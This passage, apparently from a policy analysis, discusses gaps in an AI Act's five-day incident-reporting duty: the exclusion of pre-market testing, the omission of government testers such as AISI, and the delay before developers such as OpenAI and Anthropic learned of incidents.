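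But the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the duty covers an internal prototype. The duty also falls only on developers, which leaves out a government tester such as AISI. Even where the duty clearly applies, the five days begin only when the developer knows what has happened. OpenAI took nine days to find out in July, and Anthropic took about seven months in its slowest case.
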